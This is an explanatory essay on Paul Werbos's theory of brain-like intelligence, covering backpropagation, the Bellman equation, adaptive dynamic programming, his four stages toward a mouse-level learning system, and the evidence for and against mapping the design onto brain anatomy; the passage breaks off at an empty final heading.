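# Paul Werbos's theory of brain-like intelligence and the goal of matching a mouse

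## What does Werbos think intelligence is, and why does he aim for a mouse?

Paul Werbos (born 1947) is an American researcher in applied mathematics and machine learning. His 1974 Harvard thesis first described how to train artificial neural networks by backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each part of a system affects the final result. A neural network is a web of simple computing units, and training it means adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Today's large AI systems are still trained with backpropagation. Werbos later became a program director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, and stayed until 2015. In 2009 he published *Intelligence in the Brain*, an overview of his theory, in the journal *Neural Networks*. *Describing Human Intelligence with Math*, a 2011 Live Science profile made with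 the NSF, describes that paper as a roadmap to systems that learn, imagine and create as well as a mammal's brain does.

Werbos sees general intelligence as the ability to learn from experience how to predict the world and choose actions that bring good results over time. He wanted engineers to replicate it first at the level of the smallest mouse.

### Learning to make better choices

In his 2007 chapter *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, Werbos begins with the simplest animals, which may be born with fixed rules for responding to what they sense. More advanced animals choose actions by their likely results. For Werbos, a brain functions well if its choices bring better results, and it is intelligent if it *learns* how to make better choices. By this standard, an insect with superb inborn reflexes that it could not improve would function very well but have no intelligence.

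Werbos took his measure of "better" from the mathematician John von Neumann. In *What is Mind?*, an overview on his website, he recalls that he had been trying to build such systems since he was 14 or 15, inspired partly by von Neumann's book with Oskar Morgenstern, *The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Von Neumann used chance to measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, whereas most economists before him thought preferences could only be ranked. Suppose a person who likes steak more than hamburger, and hamburger more than nothing, can have either a certain hamburger or a coin flip between steak and nothing. If they take the hamburger, they value it above the midpoint of the other two, so for them the gap between nothing and hamburger is wider than the gap between hamburger and steak. Enough choices of this kind put a number on every outcome, and those numbers make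 up the utility function, U.

In a machine, the user supplies the utility function, U. In an animal, Werbos thinks, U comes from an inborn "primary motivation system". *Values, Goals and Utility in an Engineering-Based Theory of Mammalian Intelligence* (1997) places part of that system in the hypothalamus, which responds to such things as pain and blood sugar. Werbos keeps U strictly separate from the hopes, fears and preferences that an animal acquires during its life. Those belong to a second function, J, which is a learned estimate of how much utility the animal can still gain, given its present situation. For example, pain lowers a mouse's U, while the smell of a cat, which does the mouse no harm in itself, lowers its J.

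Werbos (1994), in *The Brain as a Neurocontroller*, the edited text of a talk to neuroscientists, argued by elimination that the brain optimizes over time. The brain turns information into signals for muscles and glands, so as a whole system it is a controller. Engineers at the time had four uses for neural networks in control: doing a small job inside a conventional controller, copying an expert's movements, following a path that somebody else had laid down, and optimizing over time. The first is not really control by a network. The second and third do not fit the brain, because parents do not give a child a complete list of muscle commands to copy, and nobody gives it a trajectory for its arm. That leaves optimization. The argument depends on the list being complete, but the list covers only what engineers had tried by the early 1990s. Still, the argument explains why Werbos had little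 hope for pattern recognition, which only sorts inputs into classes and does not have to deal with the consequences of a choice. He estimated that it filled 90 percent of the papers at neural-network conferences.

### The Bellman equation

Consequences are what make choosing hard, because a good move now can spoil the position later. In 1953 the mathematician Richard Bellman found an equation that deals with this even when chance plays a part. Werbos writes it as follows:

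J(x(t)) = max over u(t) of ⟨ U(x(t), u(t)) + J(x(t+1)) ⟩ / (1 + r)

- x(t) is the state of the environment at time t, and x(t+1) is the state one step later.
- u(t) is the action, or set of actions, that the system takes at time t.
- U is the utility function, which here depends on both the state and the action.
- The angle brackets stand for the expected value: the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.
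- "Max over u(t)" means the largest value that any available action can give.
- r is a discount rate, like an interest rate. The higher it is, the less the future counts.
- J is the unknown, the value of being in a given state when one counts everything that can follow.

J appears on both sides of the equation, so solving it means finding a function that makes the two sides equal in every state. Once J is known, an agent can plan for its whole lifetime by choosing, at each step, the action with the highest expected sum of utility now and J afterwards.

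An example shows what J adds. An animal lives among three places in a row: a hill with U = 3, a valley with U = 1, and a mountain with U = 10. At each step it collects the utility of the place where it stands, then stays or moves to a neighboring place. With r = 0.25, each step divides by 1.25. On the mountain the best plan is to stay, so J = (10 + J)/1.25, which gives J = 40. The valley is one move from the mountain, so its J = (1 + 40)/1.25 = 32.8. On the hill, J = (3 + 32.8)/1.25 = 28.64 if the animal leaves. If it stays for good, J = (3 + J)/1.25, which gives only 12.

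From hill to valley to mountain, U goes from 3 to 1 to 10, while J rises from 28.64 to 32.8 to 40. An animal that followed U would never leave its hill, because the first step down cuts U by two thirds, but one that follows J goes down into the valley because J is higher there. Staying becomes the better choice only if the animal is extremely impatient, with r above 3.5, so that a payoff loses more than three quarters of its value with each step of delay.

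(Many textbooks discount only the future term and leave present utility whole. In this example their values would be 50, 41 and 35.8, each exactly 1.25 times Werbos's figure, so the animal would make the same choices.)

One can solve the equation by hand for three places, but nobody can solve it for many variables, because even thirty variables with ten levels each make 10³⁰ states. Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for this problem. In a paper written in 1967 and published in 1968, Werbos proposed building systems that *learn* an approximate J. He calls the approach adaptive dynamic programming (ADP). It is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial from rewards, but Werbos ties the learning explicitly to the Bellman equation and gives the system its utility function instead of only a score.

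### Three networks, and why they needed backpropagation

Werbos first tried a simpler idea. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested that intelligence might emerge from a vast number of neurons that all follow one learning rule. Werbos read the book in 1964 and tried hard to make the idea work, but failed. He came to think it failed because Hebb's rule essentially calculates correlations, strengthening a connection when the neurons at its two ends are active together. That is enough for an associative memory, in which one thing calls up another, but it is a poor basis for prediction or control.

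Learning from correlations alone can fail when inputs are redundant. Suppose a mouse always hears and smells a cat at the same moment, and each cue alone predicts the danger perfectly. A correlation-based rule gives full weight to both cues, so a network that adds them predicts twice the actual danger. Werbos noted in 1994 that such networks need uncorrelated inputs to avoid this error, but the brain's signals are highly redundant. A second, simpler defect is that a correlation between two neurons doesn't show whether strengthening their connection would improve the result.

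By 1971–1972 Werbos thought Hebb's dream of one kind of neuron and one learning rule had to be relaxed only slightly, from one of each to three. His Harvard thesis proposal divided the work among three networks.

The Model network predicts what will happen next, given the present state and an action. It also builds up an estimate of the real state of the world, including things the senses can't detect at that moment, such as a cat that has gone behind a wall. The Critic network takes that estimate and outputs a value for J, while the Action network takes it and outputs actions.

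Werbos describes the simplest way to train the Critic, which he named heuristic dynamic programming. Remember the state at time t and wait one step. Add the utility of the remembered state to the Critic's estimate of J for the new state. Then adjust the Critic's weights so that its estimate for the *old* state moves closer to that sum. Suppose the Critic in the hill example begins with J = 0 everywhere, and suppose that each sweep applies the rule in full to all three places at once, with the discount of 1.25 and the best available move:

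| Place | U per step | J after 1 sweep | J after 2 sweeps | J after 3 sweeps | J in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 10 | 8 | 14.4 | 19.52 | 40 |
| Valley | 1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 12.32 | 32.8 |
| Hill | 3 | 2.4 | 4.32 | 8.16 | 28.64 |

In the second sweep, staying on the hill is still worth more than leaving, 4.32 to 3.04. The mountain's value doesn't reach the hill until the third sweep, when leaving becomes worth more, 8.16 to 5.86. Each sweep extends foresight by one step. Werbos regarded this as a serious weakness, because if a step lasts a quarter of a second, each sweep adds only a quarter of a second of foresight. He tried to get around this in part of his later work.

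The Action network poses a different problem because no teacher supplies the right action. Training it requires knowing, for each weight, whether J would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger, and by how much. The weight affects the action, the action affects the Model's prediction, and the prediction affects the Critic's output. By the chain rule of calculus, these effects multiply. If one more unit of push from a leg moves the predicted position by 2 units, and each unit of position adds 3 to J, then each unit of push adds 6 to J. Changing each weight slightly and running everything again would give the same information, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for a single lesson. Backpropagation starts from J and works backward through the Critic, the Model and the Action network, reusing derivatives along the way, so it gets all million numbers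 with about as much computation as a few runs.

Backpropagation, the method that now trains image classifiers and chatbots, began as a component of a design for a whole artificial brain, as Werbos (2010) recounts in *Brain-Like Stochastic Search*. His 1974 thesis contains the proof of the chain rule behind it. The rule applies to what he called ordered derivatives and holds for any large system of differentiable steps, whether or not they are neurons. He credits Sigmund Freud with a forerunner of the idea. In Freud's early writing, an emotional charge called "cathexis" flows between neurons, and Werbos matches that flow to the backward flow of value in his design.

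Werbos and Davis (2016) report in *Regular Cycles of Forward and Backward Signal Propagation in Prefrontal Cortex* that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, objected to the idea around 1970. He argued that the brain has no clock to alternate forward and backward passes and that neurons send only all-or-nothing spikes. In reply, he was shown recordings of regularly timed bursts that varied in strength. Backpropagation became widely used in the 1980s, when David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized a simplified version.

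Much of this history comes from Werbos himself, but on the link between learning and dynamic programming there is also testimony from researchers with a competing claim. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989), Barto, Sutton and Watkins discuss a family of rules for training a critic that Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton had helped to develop in the early 1980s. They name Werbos's 1977 paper as the first they know of to suggest such algorithms in the context of dynamic programming, and note that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a rule of this family by 1959. They therefore credit Werbos with connecting these rules to Bellman's dynamic programming in 1977, rather than in his 1968 paper, but not with the idea of learning from one's own later estimates.

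Werbos proposed four minimum tests for any theory of the brain, including his own three-network model: it must work as engineering while learning everything it does, have a component for values, have another for expectations, and be able to act physically. He wrote that, as of 1995, only one class of neural-network model had passed all four, and it was his own. That claim carries somewhat less weight because he also set the tests. But he did not treat passing them as proof. In the same paper, he called those early models obsolete as accounts of a mammal's intelligence and said he now expected dozens of kinds of neuron instead of three.

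### Why a mouse

Werbos's design, which uses the Bellman equation, could be aimed at any level of ability. He chose the mouse because of how he thinks intelligence varies in nature. In his view it rises in steps, with differences of kind between steps and only smaller differences of degree within each. He relies most on evidence from the psychologist M. E. Bitterman. In one of Bitterman's tasks, the rewarded choice keeps switching. Werbos and Wack (2026) recount in *Beyond scaling* that rats got better at coping with each new switch, while fish did not, however long they trained.

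All mammals share a step on this staircase because they share the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue that other vertebrates lack. Werbos says that 99 percent of the higher parts of the human brain consists of structures also present in the smallest mouse. That figure describes anatomy, and the small remainder could still account for a great deal of ability. It matters to him because the neocortex appears to learn by the same principles throughout. When injury destroys one area, another can often take over its work if the right connections remain. A monkey has many more visual areas than a mouse, but on this view the additional areas learn in the same way. His recent paper with David Wack still puts the rodent at the base of the mammalian levels.

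The second reason to aim for a mouse is that it may have to come first. Many AI researchers held that real intelligence means reasoning with symbols, and one of them used to open his talks by asking how Einstein reasoned. Werbos answered in 1997 that he doubted anyone could build an artificial Einstein before "even the crudest version of an artificial mouse". He conceded that if the two were unrelated, it would make sense to go straight for Einstein, who is more interesting. But human symbolic reasoning is rooted in the neocortex and other structures that people share with mice, so he compared the mouse to algebra, which students have to master before calculus. This argument doesn't establish that the mouse has to come first. Evolution built reasoning on top of a mouse-like brain, but engineers might find another route, and language models have since made that possibility concrete.

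Other critics doubted that learning could account for so much of intelligence. They pointed to hoofed animals, which can see and walk almost from birth, as evidence that higher intelligence needs detailed inborn knowledge. Werbos replied that an animal born knowing something may still be able to learn the same thing. Engineers, too, start a network with their best guess at its weights and then let experience change all of them.

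Werbos also used the mouse as a standard for measuring progress. *From ADP to the Brain* (2014) defines "mouse-level computational intelligence" as a universal learning system that can learn to approach the best policy in any environment at least as well as a mouse's brain can, and it lays out four stages for getting there. In about half of the review panels he ran at the NSF, Werbos asked which proposal would do the most to advance that goal. He judged systems by their abilities, so he dismissed announcements that hardware had matched a cat's brain, because the machines had as many neurons as a cat but could not solve any of the problems a cat can. Some researchers could not get a usable J from 30 input variables, while a mouse copes with thousands or even millions.

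Werbos wrote in 2007 that understanding the mouse's mind is a step toward understanding people, but "certainly not the whole thing", because language, symbolic reasoning and much of empathy lie above the mouse's level.

Werbos thinks the brain learns an approximately optimal policy as well as its resources allow, but he does not say that brains are optimal. A mouse crossing an open field in search of food can improve its odds of survival but cannot guarantee it. He added in 2014 that the NSF had never asserted that optimization is the only principle at work in a mammal's brain. Brains have limited computing power, start from a poor position and get stuck in ruts. This is how Werbos explains why people do so many stupid things, and he points out that nobody ever learns to play perfect chess. The theory is therefore hard to refute with examples of bad decisions, since almost any blunder fits.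 Its requirements for the brain itself are more open to refutation. Choices must improve with experience, and circuits must do the work of a Model, a Critic and a backward flow of derivatives.

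## Which abilities separate a simple learning system from a mouse?

The animal in the hill example had three places to choose among, knew the result of every move and always knew where it was. A real mouse has none of these advantages. In his 2014 paper, Werbos put its harder problem into two equations. They describe the environment in which a system with mouse-level computational intelligence (MLCI) has to learn:

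Y(t) = h(X(t), E₁(t))

X(t) = f(X(t−1), u(t−1), E₂(t))

- Y(t) is what the system observes at time t.
- X(t) is the true state of the environment, which the system may be unable to observe.
- u(t−1) is the action that the system took one step earlier.
- E₁ and E₂ are random disturbances. E₁ affects what the system observes, and E₂ affects what happens.
- h and f are the rules of the environment, and the system knows neither of them.

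The system does know its utility function, U(Y), and its task is to maximize the expected value of U over time.

Because X is hidden, the system can't choose well without also learning to predict. Suppose a mouse is deciding whether to cross a lawn that looks empty. Crossing is worth 4 if no cat is nearby and −20 if one is behind the shed, while staying home is worth 0. A cat is there one time in ten. A mouse that judges only by what it sees now will always cross, since the lawn always looks the same, and it will average 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. A mouse that notices and remembers each cat's arrival will stay home on those occasions and average 3.6. For this reason, Werbos wants the Critic and Action networks to receive a condensed estimate of how probable each hidden state is. The NSF calls learning f and h "cognitive prediction" and learning to act well "cognitive optimization", and MLCI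 requires both.

The definition does not mention neurons, which explains Werbos's impatience with the cat-brain announcements. In his view, the companies behind them, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had only simulated current models of how neurons work. Such hardware may help test those models, but adding neurons to a system with the wrong learning rule doesn't give it a cat's abilities, just as more neurons would not have fixed Hebb's rule.

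Werbos divides the way to the mouse into four stages. In a blog post, *kung fu style mind discipline* (2012), he matched them loosely with animals:

| Stage | What the system can handle | Nearest animal |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Many continuous variables with no known pattern among them | None that he knows of |
| Spatial | Patterns that repeat across space | Perhaps a fish |
| Temporal | Decisions that take different lengths of time | A dinosaur |
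| Creative | A search among possible decisions | A mouse |

### Vector intelligence

At this stage the system represents the world as a long list of numbers, such as speeds and temperatures, and assumes no special relation among them. Werbos's first method for training a Critic, heuristic dynamic programming (HDP), can work with such a list, but he found it too slow for systems of even moderate complexity. After each step, HDP gives the Critic a single number as its target for J. If there are 1,000 variables and the target is 5 lower than the Critic's estimate, the difference does not show which variables were responsible.

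Between 1977 and 1981 he published an alternative, dual heuristic programming (DHP), in which the Critic learns the derivatives of J instead of J itself. It has one output for each variable, which estimates how much J would rise if that variable were slightly larger. Werbos, in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, gets the targets for these outputs by differentiating the Bellman equation. Leaving out the effects that pass through the system's own actions, the result is:

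λᵢ(t) = ∂U(t)/∂Rᵢ(t) + ⟨ Σⱼ λⱼ(t+1) · ∂Rⱼ(t+1)/∂Rᵢ(t) ⟩ / (1 + r)

Here Rᵢ is one variable in the system's estimate of the world, and λᵢ is the derivative of J with respect to Rᵢ, which economists call a shadow price. This version discounts only the future term. Suppose one more gram of food in a burrow adds 1 to utility now, and half of it will be left at the next step, when λ for food will be 5. With r = 0.25, the target for λ now is 1 + 0.5 × 5/1.25 = 3.

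DHP gives the Critic a thousand training signals per step, compared with one in HDP. It also supplies the slope of J, which the Action network learns from, whereas an estimate of J itself can be nearly right everywhere and still slope the wrong way. However, DHP needs a good Model network to supply the derivatives from one step to the next, and it suits only variables that can change by small amounts. Like HDP, it looks only one step ahead at a time.

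By 1998, at least three companies, four professors with their students and three other people had built controllers with Werbos's Model, Critic and Action networks. In simulations, the controllers intercepted missiles and kept cars from skidding on unexpected ice, and a physical one balanced a ball on a beam. Werbos reports that they outperformed other modern methods on various simulated problems, although one rival that plans explicitly over many steps remained competitive. In the same paper, he shows that none of the standard ways of training a Critic was sure to remain stable, even for a linear system without noise. A variant that fixed this almost always settled on the wrong weights when there was noise, so Werbos proposed further designs.

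### Universal learning and "no free lunch"

Werbos wanted a *universal* learning system, whereas a controller that can learn to intercept missiles may be useless for anything else. To define "universal" precisely, he supposes that the rules f and h are drawn at random from a prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible rule before any data arrive. A system is reasonably universal if it learns well across a broad enough distribution. Researchers could then compare designs by simulating many environments from that distribution.

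In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff supplied such a prior distribution for worlds made only of discrete variables, which Werbos calls level 0. It gives a rule the probability e^(−kC), where k is a constant and C is the number of symbols in a program that expresses the rule. If k = 0.693, each extra symbol halves the probability, so a 10-symbol rule is 1,024 times as probable as a 20-symbol rule. The choice of programming language matters little, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs between languages. The prior is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust.

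Some theorists object that universal learning is impossible, because "there is no free lunch". Suppose all sixteen strings of four binary digits are equally probable, and a learner that has seen 0, 0, 0 must predict the next digit. Only 0000 and 0001 remain possible, each with a probability of one half, so no method can do better than a coin flip. The same is true for longer strings.

Werbos answered in 2014 that the brain is "living proof" that some kind of universal learning is possible. This reply is weaker than he suggests, because the brain shows only that broad learning can succeed in the world where brains evolved. The objection concerns all possible worlds, most of which have no regularities to learn. His own definition contains a better answer, because a Solomonoff prior doesn't treat the worlds as equally probable and favors 0000, which a shorter program can produce. In *Time-Series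 Prediction* (2007), Werbos accepts that this preference is essential. He writes that if all models began with equal probability, the human brain could not exist, because it has too many variables to deal with. The theorem still holds, so "universal" has to mean "good across worlds that favor simple rules".

Werbos also describes an "almost-free lunch" in forecasting, which is to use a broad model that lets several series affect each other instead of a model of one series by itself. If the series is independent of the others, the broad model is less accurate at first, but the gap shrinks with experience. If the series do interact, the narrow model never catches up. However, when Werbos tried a broad model of this kind on 100 years of political data in 1973, its prediction error was twice that of a simple extrapolation. He concluded that brains need methods that remain reliable over many periods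 when the data are messy.

Solomonoff's method also can't be carried out exactly by any computer. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that powerful predictors that computers can run must be highly complex. This limits the hope of capturing all learning in a few equations, but it doesn't rule out an artificial mouse, which only has to cope with environments like a mouse's. People also dispute how much evolution builds into an animal's prior. The online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* counts the brain's rough initial wiring as a prior and treats nearly everything else as learned. A commenter objected that specialized regions appear in much the same places in different people, and even in different species.

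The theory for continuous variables was still incomplete in 2014. The statistician Andrew Barron had shown that, as the number of inputs grows, simple neural networks can approximate smooth functions with far fewer parameters than other common methods. But nobody had proved that any learning system was as universal for smooth functions as Solomonoff's is for programs. Even without such a proof, networks at Ford and Siemens that carried a memory from one step to the next did very well in forecasting competitions.

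### Spatial intelligence

A cat looks much the same on the left of an image as on the right, but a vector-level system treats the image as a plain list of numbers, so it would have to learn to recognize the cat separately in each position. If all 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 image feed into each of 100 units, the network needs 1,000,000 weights. If each unit instead has a window of 5 by 5 pixels that slides across the image and uses the same 25 weights everywhere, the network needs only 2,500 weights, 400 times fewer. Whatever it learns in one part of the image also applies in the others.

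Isabelle Guyon, Yann LeCun and others at AT&T used sliding windows in what was then the most accurate reader of ZIP code digits, and engineers now call such designs convolutional networks. In his 2007 chapter, Werbos generalized the idea from shifts in position to any symmetry of the world, under the name "stochastic invariance":

Pr( f_α(x(t+1)) | f_α(x(t)) ) = Pr( x(t+1) | x(t) ), for every α

Each f_α transforms the scene, for example by shifting it α pixels to the right. (It is unrelated to the f that governs the environment.) The formula requires the transformation to leave the odds of what comes next unchanged. Suppose a blue circle on the left has a 0.25 probability of being replaced two seconds later by a red square on the left. If swapping left and right is a symmetry of nature, the same must hold on the right. Turning the scene upside down is not a symmetry, because dropped objects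 fall toward the ground.

A brain that has learned a symmetry can train on transformed copies of its memories, so meeting a cat on the left also prepares it for one on the right. It can also shift each scene into a standard position and learn to predict only from that position. Werbos thinks human brains use the standard position and perhaps the transformed copies.

Sliding windows alone cannot solve some problems. Marvin Minsky had pointed to the task of telling whether a figure is all in one piece, which can't be determined from any one small window because a tiny gap anywhere can change the answer. In 1994 Werbos and X. Z. Pang demonstrated a network that could handle such problems, the cellular simultaneous recurrent network. It puts a copy of the same small network in every cell of a grid, and neighboring cells exchange values repeatedly until the values settle. In a maze, for example,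 information about the exit can spread around corners until it reaches every open square. Training was slow at first, but in 2006 Ilin, Kozma and Werbos reported a much faster method.

Werbos proposed the ObjectNet for cases such as electric power systems, where generators, lines and customers form an irregular web instead of a regular grid of cells. It has one small network for each type of object and reuses that network for every object of the type. With 1,000 generators and 5,000 customers, it would need to learn two small networks instead of 6,000. Ganesh Venayagamoorthy got preliminary results applying a simple version to power systems. David Fogel used another as the Critic of a chess program, which reached master level by playing against versions of itself. Werbos called it the first program to do so without a supercomputer or detailed human advice.

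These demonstrations show that a network can exploit a symmetry, but finding a symmetry is harder. To explain how a brain could learn what the objects in its ObjectNet should be, Werbos proposed the Stochastic Encoder/Decoder/Predictor, which learns to compress what it observes into a simpler form that makes prediction easier. He had proved some basic results about it in 1992, but he expected it to need many tricks to learn fast enough.

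### Temporal intelligence

Better vision does not cure the short foresight of the Critic, which gains only one step with each sweep. Werbos worked on this in *A 3-Brain Architecture for Brain-Like Intelligence*, whose main text comes from a patent application he filed in 1997. Let M be a table, or matrix, that converts values at the next step into discounted values now. For a fixed policy, J is the sum U + MU + M²U + M³U and so on, and each ordinary sweep adds one term. But the same sum is also a product:

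J = … (I + M⁸)(I + M⁴)(I + M²)(I + M)U

Here, I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Each new factor doubles the horizon and requires only squaring the previous power of M. Ten factors cover 1,024 periods, while ten ordinary sweeps reach about ten periods ahead. If a period lasts a quarter of a second, that is more than four minutes of foresight instead of two and a half seconds. But M needs a row and a column for every possible state, which makes this method unworkable for a mouse's world.

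Werbos modified the Bellman equation to exploit the fact that most states lead directly to only a few others. He groups states into blocks with few ways out. For each block, the system learns how much utility it can expect to collect inside and how the value of entering the block depends on where the system will come out. For example, ten rooms in a row might each have 100 positions, with nine doors between the rooms and one landing spot on either side of each door. For long-range planning, the system would have to keep updating the values of only the 18 landing spots rather than all 1,000 positions. It would need the other values only when deciding how to move within a room.

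In *Brain-Like Intelligent Control*, Werbos pictures the upper part of a mammal's brain as a library of "decision blocks", which work somewhat like verbs. For example, the block "go home" may activate "cross the lawn", which activates "run", and the lowest block sends out actions. Each block has its own Model, Critic and decision networks, and a goal made up of an image of the desired state and weights for which of its features matter most.

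Werbos gives equations for this stage but no results from a working system, and in 2007 he wrote that progress had been slower than he hoped. He had wanted the NSF to fund more of this work, but many of the practical applications first required vector and spatial intelligence. He also changed the design. In the late 1990s he had decided that a block should be either on or off, in a strict hierarchy. By 2007 he thought the brain's hierarchy was fuzzy and only implicit, with one decision calling another much as a program calls a subroutine.

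### Creative intelligence

A mouse can improve its stride by small adjustments, but decisions are harder to improve because small steps may not lead from one decision to a better one. Werbos's example is the board game Go. A player can smoothly adjust the hand movement that places a stone, but must choose where to place it from the board's 361 points, and there is nothing halfway between two points. A method that makes only small improvements can get stuck at any of them.

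J can lead the animal off its hill and up the mountain only if the Critic has learned about the mountain. An animal that has never been there needs another source of experience. In what Werbos calls "imagination," the brain generates possible situations and trains its Critic on them, perhaps in dreams. He discussed the idea with Richard Sutton in the late 1980s, and Sutton's "Dyna" systems implemented a version of it. Werbos uses the term "creativity proper" for the ability to come up with decisions worth evaluating.

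Werbos defined creativity as a specific task, "brain-like stochastic search". The system faces a family of problems, U(u, α), where α describes the particular problem and u is a possible solution. It must learn to propose good values of u for a given α, with some randomness. In the problem of finding the shortest tour of 100 cities, α would be the map and u the route. After practice on many maps, the system should suggest promising routes for a new map, and an ordinary search could then refine them. Werbos also suggests a "temperature" that controls the randomness, low when the animal has to decide quickly and high when it has time to explore.

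He called the design of such networks "almost a blank slate". He gave NSF grants to three researchers to start on the problem, but in 2010 he judged that they "did not really succeed in addressing it head-on". His 2009 paper, *Intelligence in the Brain*, proposed how mammals might solve the problem. He suggested that the kind of mechanism reptiles use to map physical space also maps the space of possible decisions in mammals. This was a hypothesis about where to look for a design, and he had no working system to support it.

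### The ladder of animals, and what lies above the mouse

Werbos bases that hypothesis partly on evolution. He had read that the six-layered neocortex of mammals arose from a merger of two older, three-layered structures. One dealt with space and the other with decisions, so their union could have let the mouse explore decisions as if they were places. In a note at the end of his 2012 post, he admits some doubt about the anatomy, because when he rechecked one of his sources, he found that it called one of the two structures the "external striatum" and not a cortex. Bennett (2024) instead derives the neocortex from a single older region, the dorsal cortex. But Bennett's list of what early mammals gained resembles what Werbos expected. It includes learning from what would have happened after a different choice, and "vicarious trial and error", or trying out actions mentally before taking one.

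The ladder is less secure as a ranking of living animals. Werbos places birds below mice because they lack a six-layered cortex, and in 2007 he guessed that their decisions were "unimaginative". That is hard to reconcile with New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools to pull insects out of holes. Gogola and Wildenberg (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, call even defining intelligence "challenging and fraught". On his website, Werbos concedes that the ladder is a simplification and that once people start to build such systems, the levels look more like a lattice, in which some levels are not simply above or below others. Engineers can still use the four stages as an order of work if the animals turn out not to fit them.

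In his 2009 paper and a 2012 sequel, Werbos draws the levels as a mountain that continues above the mouse. He describes the higher levels in another post, *questions about my post on stages of intelligent systems* (2012). The first level above the mouse is "semiotic", or symbolic, intelligence, which makes full use of language and reasoning. He thinks people are born somewhere short of this level, with a new ability to learn from the experience of others as if it were their own, and that with discipline they can learn to imitate full symbolic reasoning. Beyond that he places systems that use quantum computing and "multimodular" systems, in which many similar modules share what they learn, as if people could swap memory disks. He sees no evidence that the human brain has the hardware for either, and he says there are no functioning designs or true mathematical models for any level above the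 mouse.

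## Does a real brain work the way his theory says?

Werbos meant his design as an account of real brains as well as a plan for engineers. In a diagram published in 1987, Werbos matched his three networks to parts of a mammal's brain. He added the basal ganglia later:

| Part of the brain | Role in the theory |
|---|---|
| Hypothalamus | Supplies the utility function, U |
| Limbic system, which handles emotion | Critic |
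| Cortex, together with the thalamus that relays signals to it | Model |
| Basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the cortex | Commit the animal to a decision |
| Cerebellum, at the back of the brain | Fast Action network for the muscles |

The match is most direct for the Model. The neuroscientists Nicolelis and Chapin found cells in the thalamus whose firing predicted that of other cells. When they cut the existing connections, the circuit learned to predict again. Werbos took this as clear evidence that the cortex and thalamus form a Model network. The experiment shows that the circuit learns to predict, but several learning rules could produce this.

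As evidence that the brain has a Critic, Werbos cites later work on dopamine and old findings that cells in the limbic system carry "secondary reinforcement", a learned signal that something good or bad is coming. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, note that a rule called temporal-difference learning describes how dopamine neurons behave. That rule is essentially Werbos's heuristic dynamic programming. So the dopamine evidence supports a Critic, but one that learns by the method he had found too slow for large problems.

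Werbos admitted in 1997 that the basal ganglia were a "gaping hole" in his earlier theories. He filled it with the decision blocks of his temporal stage. In his view, the fifth layer of the cortex suggests options, partly at random, and the basal ganglia give each a go or a no-go. For a mouse at the edge of a lawn, the cortex might suggest "cross", "wait" and "go home", and the basal ganglia would commit it to one. Since Werbos revised the design partly to fit the anatomy, the fit is weak evidence that the design is right.

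### Two brains in one

Werbos's designs for the cortex are too slow to control smooth movement on their own. A network that can find its way through a maze has to pass values around many times before they settle. Werbos puts the cortex's rate at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, whereas smooth movement needs 100 to 200. In a theory he began in 1987 and had worked out by 1992, he proposed that a mammal has two learning systems, each with its own Critic. The slow upper system consists of the cortex, thalamus and limbic system. The fast lower system is mainly the cerebellum and the inferior olive, a small brainstem structure that sends the cerebellum training signals.

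Werbos compares the upper brain to a coach and the lower brain to a football player. The coach sees further and sets the values, and the player learns to move in ways that satisfy the coach. For example, a mouse's upper brain might judge every quarter of a second that the space under a shed is worth more than the open lawn. Between judgments, the cerebellum can adjust the legs 25 to 50 times to get the mouse there.

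Werbos at first doubted that a brain could run fast loops inside slow ones. In 1990 he presented the mathematics at a symposium, where Walter Freeman described a model of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. The model had an inner loop of about 400 cycles a second inside an outer rhythm of about 4, which allows 100 inner steps before each answer. Some researchers put the inner rate nearer 80, which would still allow 20 steps.

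Werbos also made a testable prediction about the lower brain. He argued that the olive must send the cerebellum a separate derivative of J for each action, and that the olive therefore has to learn too. Only two bundles of fibers could carry the information it would need to learn, so cutting the right one should stop or greatly change its learning. A small project at Northwestern University planned to look for learning in olive cells, but the researchers could not keep a culture of the cells alive and never ran the test.

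### Why neuroscientists doubted a backward pass

The riskiest part of the theory is its claim that the cortex alternates between a forward pass, which calculates, and a backward pass, which carries derivatives for learning. In 1994 Werbos wrote that some form of backpropagation "almost certainly must exist in the brain", because he knew of no other way to train such a large system.

There were good reasons to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation. Signals normally cross a synapse, the junction between two neurons, in one direction, but backpropagation needs information to return along the same route. The network also has to store its forward results until the derivatives come back, and it needs the clock that Minsky had said the brain lacks. Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, published a well-known critique in 1989. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle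 to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), such criticism greatly reduced interest in the idea until machine learning succeeded with backpropagation in the 2010s.

Werbos recalls that many people ridiculed his prediction of backward synapses. He later pointed to a receptor on the sending side of some synapses, and to electrical pulses that travel back into a neuron's own branches. Those findings show that signals can travel backward, but not that these signals carry derivatives. The team that found the receptor thought it might only help adjust the synapse beside it.

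The evidence for a clock was somewhat better. Part of the thalamus sends regular timing signals to the cortex, where they reach the giant pyramidal cells, the main output neurons, partway along their length. Werbos thinks the cell combines a prediction with new evidence there. If the first part of a cell predicts that a hidden cat is 10 meters away and the senses suggest 12, the next part might revise the estimate to 11. The final part would add random noise to reflect the remaining uncertainty. The timing signals would keep these steps in order.

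### The search for a clock in a rat's brain

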